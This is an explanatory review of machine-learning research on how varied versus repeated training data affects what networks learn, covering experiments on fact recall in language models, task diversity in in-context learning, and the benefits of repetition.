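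The benefit may not outweigh this drawback. Based on the table, training on the generated images would raise Llama's overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the questions it faced were misleading, and Qwen's only if more than about 24% were. In the original benchmarks, the reviewers judged that a misleading cue had fooled GPT-4o on only 0.3% of all questions. Although that count leaves out cues that fool only other models, it is far below both thresholds.

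Yang and colleagues also varied the share of misleading images while keeping the size of the training set fixed. As the share rose, accuracy improved on unseen cues and fell on ordinary questions. They take this as evidence that more diverse cues help, but the number of kinds of cue rose along with the share of misleading images, so either could explain the result. A cleaner test would keep the share constant and change only the number of kinds.

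They suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had previously relied on shortcuts there. The models could instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. The training images used different kinds of cues, but they all shared one accident: the answer suggested by the most obvious cue was wrong. Avoiding that answer would help with unseen misleading cues but reduce accuracy on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right.

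Neither model can have always followed such a rule, because both still did much better than chance on ordinary questions. Training on a mixture of generated and ordinary images would have penalised the rule, yet it preserved most of the improvement on unseen cues. It did not fully restore accuracy on ordinary questions, however. The models may have learned partly to examine images more carefully and partly to avoid obvious answers.

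Pictures in which the obvious cue is right, such as one of a person holding an umbrella in the rain, could show whether a model had learned to look at the whole scene or to avoid the obvious answer. The first kind of model would still answer that it is raining, while the second would tend to choose something else.

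## Language models told a fact once or in many wordings

A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If a fact appears in only one text, the model can learn to predict it from accidental details of that text, such as the wording or the topic of the previous sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model relies less on such details when it is trained on the same fact in several versions.

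They invented 100,000 people, because a model trained on internet text might already have seen the test questions. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The place of work depended on the employer, and everything else was random. Each biography gave the six facts in that order, one per sentence. A program picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 options. The person's full name appeared only in the first sentence.

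The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the biographies until it could predict the facts in them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as where someone was born, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The network had memorised these people's biographies but had never seen a question about them.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
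|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wordings in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording in different random orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings in random orders | 96.6% |

More repetition can't explain these gains, because every network trained for 80,000 steps on about 540 biographies of each person. In the first two rows these were all copies of one text, and in the others about 108 copies of each of five texts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network more than five times as large on 1,350 repetitions of each person's single biography, and it still could not answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set.

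The differences between the rows make sense given what always comes before a fact. In the standard order, the birth date and birth city always come before the employer. There are about 13 million combinations of date and city, so among 100,000 people each combination almost always identifies one person. The network can therefore predict the employer from the date and city without linking it to the name, but a question contains only the name.

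Rewording the sentences makes particular phrases less useful as clues, but the date and city, which are incidental, still come before the employer every time. Shuffling the sentences as well leaves the name as the only clue that comes before the employer in every version.

Shuffling the facts once for each person lowered accuracy. The order differed between people but stayed the same for each person. Shuffling also removed the one advantage of the standard order, which put the birth date straight after the name. Networks trained on the standard order got 33% of birth dates right and did poorly on the other facts.

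### Links to the name and to the sentence before

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the networks had linked each fact to. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's internal state. The researchers froze the trained network, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and gave it a biography. They then trained probes to predict all six facts from the network's state at each of six points in the text, one just before each fact.

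After training on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at the earlier points, little better than always guessing the most common employer. Just before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The network could complete the sentence after reading the rest of the biography, but not from the person's name alone. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly at the first point, before the network had read any of them.

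A second kind of probe used only a person's name as the network's input. Across the different training sets, the probe's accuracy closely matched the network's accuracy on questions. This is partly expected, since both tests require getting from a name to a fact. But it suggests that the failure arose when the network first learned the biographies, and that better fine-tuning would not have fixed it.

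The researchers also shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the subject, and the employer before the place of work. Probes then predicted the second fact in a pair much better once the network had processed the first. Adding more versions of each biography weakened this dependence but did not remove it, as one would expect if the order within each pair was an incidental feature that all the versions shared.

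Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the problem comes from reading only from left to right by training a network that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It did well on birth dates and subjects of study but struggled with the other facts, even when trained on varied biographies. Their explanation is that the best clue to a missing word is often the word next to it. For example, "Bellevue" helps predict "WA" (the state of Washington), so the network learns to link the two words instead of linking both to the person. Rewording the rest of the sentence leaves the two words next to each other.

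### People described only once

On the internet, some people appear in thousands of texts, but most appear in very few. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people had one biography each, with its sentences in a random order. They fine-tuned the network only on questions about the celebrities, then asked it about the original people.

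Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. It rose from 10.0% to 76.3% with more natural biographies written by Llama, a language model. Probing also showed that the model now linked facts about people with one biography more directly to their names.

The network had apparently learned from the celebrities to link facts to names, and it did the same for people described in only one version. Like the infants in Perry's study, it had acquired a useful bias from varied examples.

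But adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrity biographies did not help the network answer questions about the original people. The celebrity biographies also helped less when their sentence order varied but that of the original biographies was fixed.

Including the questions from the start also gave good results with one biography per person. A network trained on everyone's biographies mixed with questions about half the people answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. Questions made up about 80% of this training material. For the half with questions, the network first learned the facts from the questions and only later linked them to the biographies. In effect, the questions gave it a second version of each fact.

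### Separating a fact from its template

Rewording a biography can change sentence length, the position of a fact and the words around it. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built an artificial language in which they could control each of these separately.

A fact in this language is a pair of symbols, which could stand for "France" and "Paris". A template has two slots for the fact, one in each half of the text, and fills the rest with background symbols. Each template has its own probabilities for which background symbol follows another. The researchers used 100 facts, ten templates, three background symbols and texts of 50 symbols. In the test, a network reads the first half of a text, including the first symbol of the fact, and has to write the second half.

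Variety here means the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1, each fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. The test uses each fact in the templates it did not appear in during training, so the network has seen both the fact and the template, but never together.

Changing the variety does not change how often each fact appears in training. Based on the size of the training run, each fact appeared about 19,000 times. At the lowest variety, all 19,000 appearances used one template, and at the highest, about 2,100 used each of nine templates.

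All the networks eventually recalled facts perfectly in the templates they had trained on. In new combinations, networks trained with the lowest variety failed badly at recalling facts when the slots were in different places in different templates. When the slots were in the same place in every template and only the background rules differed, low variety delayed recall only slightly. The researchers think the fixed position indicated where the fact belonged, so the networks had less to learn from variety.

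Low variety could also make the network worse at predicting the background in new combinations. This happened with longer training when the background rules differed between templates and each fact appeared in only one or two of them.

High variety also slowed learning at first, much as Raviv and colleagues found in studies of people. After about 3,000 training steps, networks trained with intermediate variety recalled facts best. By 16,000 steps, those trained with high variety had caught up. Networks trained with very low variety made little further progress, except where the slots had a fixed position. Networks with ten layers learned faster than those with one or four, but they too failed to recall facts at the lowest variety.

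### Why retraining the last layer does not help

The networks were large enough to recall every fact in every template, and a network that did so would also have fit the low-variety training data perfectly. Behnia and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem lies in which solution training finds. With low-variety data, gradient descent found a network that fit the data without separating facts from templates.

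They first looked for the problem in the last layer, which turns the network's final features into a probability for each possible next symbol. If the features were good and the last layer merely used them badly, retraining that layer on varied data could fix the network. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported in 2022 that retraining the last layer was enough to make networks robust to misleading correlations.

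Behnia and colleagues took a network trained at the lowest variety and retrained only its last layer, from scratch, on data with a variety of 0.9. Performance in new combinations barely improved. They then kept the features of a network trained at 0.9 and retrained its last layer on data with a variety of 0.1. This network handled new combinations perfectly.

The difference was therefore in the features. A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it cannot, for example, distinguish two facts that produce the same features in an unfamiliar template. If the features represent a fact the same way in every template, weights learned in one template will work in the others.

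However, further training on uniform data degraded the good features. When the researchers unfroze the whole high-variety network and continued training it at the lowest variety, it performed worse in new combinations.

They then copied parts of a well-trained high-variety network into a new one and trained the rest of the new network at the lowest variety. The embeddings turn each input symbol into a list of numbers. Attention determines which earlier symbols affect the prediction at each position. The MLPs process each position separately. The table shows the results after 10,000 of 30,000 training steps, with templates that differed in both slots and background.

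| Parts from the high-variety network | Symbols of the right kind in each position | Right fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 48% |
| MLPs | 57% | 37% |
| Last layer | 59% | 60% |
| Attention | 97% | 32% |
| Embeddings | 99% | 5% |
| Attention and last layer | 99% | 83% |
| Embeddings and last layer | 99% | 89% |
| Attention, embeddings and last layer | 100% | 96% |

In the first column, a score near 50% usually means that the fact's second symbol is missing or misplaced. The network with no copied parts gave the right fact 48% of the time, so it must often have put the right symbol in the wrong place. With good embeddings alone, by contrast, the network nearly always put a fact symbol in the right slot, but usually chose the wrong symbol.

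Copying either the embeddings or the attention corrected the positions, but recalling the right fact also required a good last layer. Copying the last layer alone made the network learn facts faster at first but had not fixed recall by the end of training. These parts had to work together, so replacing or retraining only one of them was not enough. The copied parts came from a network that had already seen the same facts in nine templates, so the experiment shows where the damage was but not how to repair it without varied data.

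The last layer also seems to cause the slow start at high variety. When the researchers copied that layer from the trained network into new networks and froze it, the new networks learned facts at about the same speed whatever the variety.

Behnia and colleagues also compared internal states at the fact's first symbol in networks trained on templates that differed only in their slots. These states grouped mainly by fact, even in new combinations and at low variety, so the networks could apparently recognise the first symbol. With more variety, grouping by template weakened while grouping by fact stayed about the same. Variety made irrelevant information less prominent, as averaging did in the linear model by diluting private features.

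### Paraphrases for models that already know a language

Both studies trained networks from scratch. A large language model's training data already includes many facts in many versions, so the model may resemble the network trained on data about celebrities and need fewer versions of a new fact.

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about US events from August to November 2023. The models' original training data ended before these events. They tested the models on 910 four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. They also trained other copies of the models on ten paraphrases of each passage, written by GPT-4.

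| Model | No extra training | Trained on the original text | Trained with paraphrases | Relevant text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the original text helped two models slightly and made Llama 2 much worse. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three. But the gains over no extra training were modest, between 4 and 11 percentage points.

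Paraphrases also add repetition. A model that reads ten paraphrases once sees each fact about ten times as often as a model that reads the original once, and Ovadia and colleagues don't report a comparison in which a model reads the original as many times. Their results alone therefore can't show whether repetition or varied wording raised accuracy. Their explanation combines the two, suggesting that new knowledge "must be repeated in numerous ways".

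The biography and template experiments fixed the number of presentations, so they don't have this problem, but they used small networks trained from scratch. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, addressed the problem in pretrained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. They taught the models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One form of training repeated the fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge.

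Some test questions asked only for the fact. Others required the model to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The researchers marked each answer both strictly, accepting only the right conclusion (the cold would melt the container), and leniently, also accepting an answer that stated the fact correctly but did not apply it.

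After repeated training, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact that they failed to use. After varied training, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A small gap could also mean that a model had learned nothing, but strict scores on questions that required using the fact were higher after varied training than after repeated training.

The researchers then continued the repeated training for up to 192 steps. The models still did well on questions that asked for the fact, but they did not consistently improve at using it, so more repetition did not substitute for variety in this respect.

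Some of the 24 examples also gave the model extra information by working out consequences of the fact. To test whether this information caused the improvement, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 varied prompts that only asked it to recall or rephrase the fact. The gap between lenient and strict scores still fell, from 27.4 points to 5.4, so varied wording seems to account for most of the reduction. However, the training examples and test questions may resemble each other in style, because the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote both, though in separate runs.

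In another task, repetition made a model worse at handling new wordings. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learn to match search queries to web pages. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model saw each pair of query and page 16 times instead of twice, its accuracy on new queries for pages in the training set fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, compared with 13.7% before it had trained on any of these pairs. After 16 presentations, it ranked the right page first for 67.4% of the queries it had trained on. The paper reports that spreading the presentations over different queries for the same page helped with new queries.

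### Variety without extra text

If the model only has to be kept from relying on one exact wording, one could vary its internal response to a sentence instead of rewriting the sentence. In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added small networks to the early layers of Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter model. These networks add random noise to the model's internal state during training. The researchers first trained the networks on paraphrases of other sentences, so that the noise would change the internal state roughly as a paraphrase would.

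They tested this on three sets of questions, each with a short document that contained the answer. After fine-tuning on the documents alone, the models answered 63% to 82% of the questions exactly. Adding paraphrases raised these scores by 2 to 3 percentage points, and adding the learned noise instead raised them by 2 to 6 points. Combining noise and paraphrases worked better than paraphrases alone.

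The noise method used no additional documents about the facts, so extra copies of the text can't explain its benefit. But the method can process each sentence several times with different noise, so it doesn't fully control for repetition. It's unclear how closely the noise has to resemble a paraphrase. An existing method that adds random noise to the embeddings helped little or not at all, but on one of the question sets, untrained noise gave nearly as many exact answers as learned noise in the same layers.

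The scores after training on one document are much higher than the 9.7% in the biography experiment. Vicuna's earlier training probably helped, and so did the documents, which were often just the question and answer rewritten as a statement. When Kang and colleagues used the original, longer documents for one of the question sets, fine-tuning raised the share of exact answers only from 10.0% to 16.7%, and the learned noise brought it to 19.0%. A model can therefore do well after reading one wording if the test question closely resembles it.

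### Facts in the prompt

A user can also put a fact in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares these two methods in a controlled study. Ovadia and colleagues also compared them in the study of recent events, where they used a search program to find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. Every model did much better with these passages than after fine-tuning with paraphrases. For Mistral, fine-tuning with paraphrases raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while adding passages to the prompt raised it by 39.

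That comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the researchers had written each question from a particular passage that the search could find. With the text in its prompt, Mistral scored lower after training with paraphrases (83.0%) than without the training (87.5%). Ovadia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged some of the model's other abilities.

O'Neill and colleagues put the right fact in the prompt themselves, so no search was needed. The original model answered 91% of the questions correctly under lenient marking, compared with 4% without the fact. It had not been trained on the fact and had seen it in only one wording.

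The likely reason is that a model processes a fact in its prompt together with the question, but can retrieve a fact stored in its parameters only if something in the question triggers recall. After training on one biography, a name alone did not trigger recall, although the rest of the biography did. The hint about the fortress story helped Gick and Holyoak's participants in a similar way. Varied training seems to increase the number of questions that trigger recall of a stored fact.

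### How later lessons affect earlier facts

Models often have to learn new facts in successive rounds of training, and each round can interfere with what they learned before. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another and then asked it about the first nineteen. By strict marking, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned every fact by repetition, and 46% when it had learned them all from varied examples.

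Varied examples might have made each fact harder to forget, or they might have done less damage to facts learned earlier. To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model one fact, in one wording or in many, and then ten more facts, again in one wording or in many. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the model learned the other ten.

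| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts learned by repetition | Ten later facts learned from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How long the model remembered the first fact depended on how it learned the later facts, not on whether it had learned the first one from varied examples. This may be because repeating a single statement teaches the model to answer every question in much the same way, including questions about earlier facts. Varied examples contain different questions with different answers, so training on them would discourage this.

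The later training had not completely erased the earlier facts. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact before learning it, just after learning it, and at the end of the sequence of twenty. In 54 cases after training by repetition, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, it still kept 69% of the increase in the statement's log probability from learning the fact.

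## How many different tasks a model needs before it learns the rule

A model can only memorize a fact, but it can apply a rule to cases it has never seen. Researchers have therefore tested how many different tasks a model must train on before it learns a method that works for new tasks, and not just a separate answer for each training task.

### A million examples divided among the rules

In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small language models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each input contains a rule and a string, and the model has to apply the rule at the first place it fits. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi".

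Every training set had one million examples, but the researchers divided them among different numbers of rules. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed, although they had seen each rule applied to more than 3,300 strings. Models trained on 1,000 rules or more succeeded, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change was sharpest at around 400 rules.

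A model could fit the training set by memorising that "iss" becomes "art", or by copying the replacement from the rule in its input. If "iss" appears in only one training rule, both methods give the right answer for every string that contains it, so more strings would not favour either method. More rules would favour copying, because each one adds a replacement to memorise but makes copying no harder. This could explain the threshold, but the experiments measured only accuracy. The first version of the study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), lists the lack of a theory as a limitation.

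The threshold was similar when some rules did not apply to their strings and the model had to return the string unchanged, as when "iss → art" was paired with "canada". Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged. Once they had trained on about 400 rules, they also made the right replacements with new rules.

The examples did not have to be divided evenly among the rules if there were enough rules. With 10,000 rules, models did well even when a few rules accounted for most of the examples. With 1,000, accuracy fell steeply as the division became more uneven. The researchers attribute this to many rules becoming so rare that the models were in effect training on fewer than 500 rules.

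### Rules that share a pattern

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the rules to strings with particular patterns. In one set, each letter was repeated several times, as in "aaabbb → bbbccc". In another, a group of letters was repeated, and in the third, a group alternated with its mirror image. They trained models on strings with many repetitions and tested them on strings with fewer.

Models trained on one kind of pattern could apply new rules with the same amount of repetition, but they scored zero when there was less repetition. Heavy repetition was an incidental feature of all their training examples, and adding rules that shared it did not help. Combining the first two kinds of pattern did not help either. With all three kinds combined, models trained on 5,000 rules reached high accuracy on less repetitive strings, while those trained on 500 still failed.

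The strings to be rewritten can also share an incidental feature, such as the number of matches after the first, which is irrelevant because only the first match matters. The table shows accuracy on new rules when the test strings had from one to 20 matches.

| Matches in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
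| Always 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| Always 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| Always 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Models needed far fewer rules when the number of matches varied. Those trained on 1,000 rules with a varying number of matches did better than those trained on 2,000 rules with any fixed number. But every model trained on 200 rules failed, even when the number of matches varied.

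### Code and general instructions

Large language models can already replace strings, so the researchers gave Llama 2 the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and encrypting the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When they fine-tuned it on only a few rules, it learned to leave a sentence alone if the rule did not apply, but not to replace and encrypt a word. With more rules in a training set of the same size, it also learned to replace and encrypt.

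*Only-If* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) extends the work to ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on 20,000 examples and measured its average accuracy on four programming tests. With coding examples alone, it scored 64.2%. When general instructions replaced 2,000 of these examples, it scored 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% it scored with 75,000 coding examples. But when general instructions replaced 5,000, the score fell to 64.5%. In this case, variety helped until the model had too few examples of the task itself.

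They also trained a general-purpose model, Mistral, on varying amounts of maths, coding and reasoning problems. It averaged 41.7 on a broad set of tests after training on 80,000 of these problems, and 44.9 after training on 10,000 of them plus 10,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of more general instructions.

Most of this advantage came from a test of following precise instructions, which the added data may have resembled more closely. Without that test, the model trained on 80,000 problems scored 51.6, and the model trained on the smaller mixture scored 49.0. At 80,000 examples, the best mixture scored 51.9, 0.3 points more than the model trained on the problems alone. These results don't show a general advantage for variety as clearly as the string experiments do, because changing the source of the data changes more than its variety.

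### Recalling a task or solving it afresh

In the string task, the input includes the rule. In the linear regression experiments in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), the model has to work out the rule from examples in its prompt.

Each task is a hidden list of numbers, called a weight vector. Each pair consists of a random list of inputs and an output, which is calculated by multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and adding some random noise. The model sees several pairs from the same weight vector and must then predict the output for a new list of inputs. The main experiments used eight weights and up to 16 pairs.

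In an invented example with two weights, suppose the hidden vector is (2, −1) and the noise happens to be zero. The model receives two examples, in which the input (1, 0) gives 2 and the input (0, 1) gives −1. It must then predict the output for (1, 1), which is 1.

A model can do this by recalling the weight vectors it trained on. It checks how well each one fits the pairs and takes a weighted average, in which a vector with total squared error *E* has a weight proportional to

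exp(−*E*/2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. If the model trained only on (2, −2) and (0, 3), their errors are 1 and 20, so nearly all the weight goes to (2, −2). The model therefore predicts 0. More pairs would not help much, because the right vector isn't among those it can recall.

The alternative is to solve the regression from scratch. The best general method here is ridge regression, which fits weights to the pairs but pulls them towards zero to allow for noise. From the two pairs above, it estimates (1.6, −0.8) and predicts 0.8. With more pairs, its estimate gets closer to the hidden vector, whether or not the model has trained on that vector.

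If the hidden vector is one the model trained on, recall is more accurate because it needs fewer pairs to identify the vector. Training therefore rewards recall, and a model that solves every regression from scratch does not achieve the lowest possible training error.

### More data can push a model either way

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on different numbers of weight vectors. The total number of training sequences stayed at 128 million, so more vectors meant fewer sequences for each. With up to about 64 vectors, the model performed almost exactly like the recall method, doing very well on those vectors and poorly on new ones. As the number of vectors increased, its performance gradually approached that of ridge regression.

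The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding any vectors. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, the extra data moved the model's predictions further from those of ridge regression. Above the threshold, it moved them closer, so the model got better at new tasks. The threshold was the same when the researchers trained the model for longer instead of using larger batches.

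A model can do well on new tasks even when the number of training tasks is below the threshold. With 1,024 vectors, for instance, it already did better on new tasks than pure recall would have, but more training on the same vectors would have moved it towards recall. Whether more data for each task helps or hurts performance on new tasks therefore depends on the number of training tasks.

A model that stores only approximate copies of its training vectors could produce a similar result, since it might do better on vectors close to them. The researchers therefore built a version of the recall method that blurred each stored vector, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it had learned more than a blurred list of its training tasks.

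The number of vectors needed rose from about 16,000 with eight weights to about 66,000 with 32. That growth is roughly proportional to the number of weights, whereas the number needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller transformer needed fewer vectors, between 2,048 and 4,096, and making it larger raised the number needed. Penalising large parameters lowered the number needed but made the model less accurate.

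### How far apart the training tasks are

A large set of weight vectors can still lack variety if they all point in similar directions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread by drawing the training vectors from a cap around one pole of a sphere. The polar angle of the cap's edge measures the spread, so a 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it.

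In the main experiment, the researchers drew a new vector from the cap for every training sequence, so the models never ran short of distinct tasks. Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse on those outside it. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had seen no training vectors.

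The transition happened at about the same angle in models with two, three and ten layers. It also stayed there when the number of weights changed, even though a cap of a given angle then covers a different share of the sphere. A 120-degree cap covers 75% of the sphere with three weights, but about 94% with ten. The angle between the training and test tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of possible tasks that could appear in training.

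The 120-degree figure changes with the setup. It rose to about 135 degrees when the researchers added noise to the outputs or had the model sort inputs into two classes. In a nonlinear version of the task, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how they drew the parameters.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of vectors and the size of the cap, training 480 models. Models trained on too few vectors failed on new vectors even inside the cap. Models trained on many vectors from a small cap succeeded inside it but failed outside. Only models trained on enough vectors from a wide enough cap succeeded everywhere. As with the string models trained on a single pattern, training on more tasks did not make up for a lack of spread.

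Specialising did help when the prompt contained only a few pairs. In that case, models trained on small caps predicted new tasks from the same cap better than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about where the vector lies. The models had learned a bias towards vectors in that cap, which hurt their predictions when the vector came from elsewhere.

### Why the change can be sudden or gradual

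Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how a network comes to use one method or the other. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the previous one. They trained small transformers on different numbers of chains and compared the networks' predictions with those of four methods.

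Two of the methods work for any chain. One predicts the next state from how often each state has appeared in the sequence so far. The other, which is more accurate, uses how often each state has followed the current one. The remaining two use the same kinds of statistics to identify which training chain produced the sequence, then use that chain's memorized probabilities.

Every network began with the first general method. Networks trained on few chains then moved gradually to recall, while the error of those trained on many dropped suddenly as they learned the more accurate general method.

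That method requires two layers. The first adds information about the previous state at each position, and the second uses it to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed them. Neither layer helps much without the other, which may be one reason the improvement is so sudden.

The researchers explain the outcome as a race between the parts of the network that implement each method. The time needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of chains, whereas recall takes longer to learn when there are more chains to store. There are therefore two thresholds:

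- Below the first threshold, the network learns recall before it can learn the accurate general method.
- Between the two, it learns the general method first but later replaces it with recall.
- Above the second, it appears to keep the general method indefinitely, because it does not have the capacity to store and retrieve so many chains.

A network between the two thresholds can therefore pass a test on new tasks at one point in training and fail it later. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their smaller transformer. Below its threshold, the model's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. But limited capacity may not fully explain the threshold in regression, since widening their larger transformer did not change it.

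Other recent theoretical work also finds that a general method can be temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model of documents drawn from a mixture of topics. With enough topics, a general solution appears first, and one specialised for the training topics later replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training error falls steadily regardless of the number of tasks, but error on new tasks rises during training if there are few tasks and falls if there are many.

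A model's performance can change suddenly during training or as the number of tasks increases. The Markov chain networks improved suddenly during training. In the regression experiments, performance changed smoothly as the number of vectors increased, though more sharply when there was more data for each vector. Raventós and colleagues expect a true jump only with unlimited data.

Training on more tasks can also make a model less accurate on those tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that can adapt its features during training with one that can't. When 1.2 million training prompts were divided among 24 to 192 tasks, more tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new tasks for both learners. The learner with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks, while the one that could adapt its features mainly became more accurate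 on new tasks.

### When repeated examples work better

Even so, Charton and Kempe (2024) found in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* that repeating training examples can help a model learn, at least on three mathematical tasks. They fixed the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct.

One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. The researchers counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could identify. After training on about a billion examples, models that saw 25 million distinct ones, about 42 times each, identified 62 divisors, while models that saw only new examples identified 27. But models trained on only one million distinct examples overfitted and got stuck at 21.

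In the second task, a model had to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Each model in the table trained on 600 million examples in total.

| Distinct examples | Average times seen | Average accuracy | Models that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
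| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Models that saw only fresh examples scored about 3%, about the same as always answering 0. None learned the task when the researchers extended training to two billion examples, although five of 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples did.

Charton and Kempe do not know why repetition helps. The particular examples repeated seem to matter little, because selecting them deliberately worked no better overall than picking them at random.

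Repetition can also help when people fine-tune language models to reason. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every training run had 51,200 updates, each on a single example, but the number of distinct examples varied. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

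| Distinct examples | Times seen | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did much better with several passes through fewer examples than with a single pass through all 51,200. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison, if anything, favoured variety. The gains stopped at about the point where a model had memorised its training examples, and further repetition made the two Qwen models worse.

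Part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. A model that doesn't finish can't give the right answer, however well it reasons. Every training solution was finished, so a model could learn to finish from a small set.

The content of the solutions seems to have mattered less. Models trained on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bring out abilities the model already had instead of teaching it new ones, but they leave the cause of the effect open.

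### When repetition and variety compete

If the total number of training examples is fixed, every repetition takes the place of a new example. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested training with and without this limit in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to maths problems, for 640 steps in each run.

| Training data | Competition maths | Coding | Graduate-level science |
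|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, seen once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 examples, seen eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 examples, seen eight times | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

In the first two rows, the model processed the same total number of examples, and repetition worked better. In the third row, each step used eight times as many examples, which allowed both repetition and variety. The model did better still, although the larger batches may also have helped by making each update less noisy.

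Charton and Kempe combined repeated and fresh examples without increasing the total amount of training. They set aside 50,000 random examples of the divisor task and used them for a quarter of the training, so the model saw each one about 3,000 times. The other three quarters used fresh examples. These models identified 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models that saw only fresh examples. The method worked only when each batch contained both kinds.

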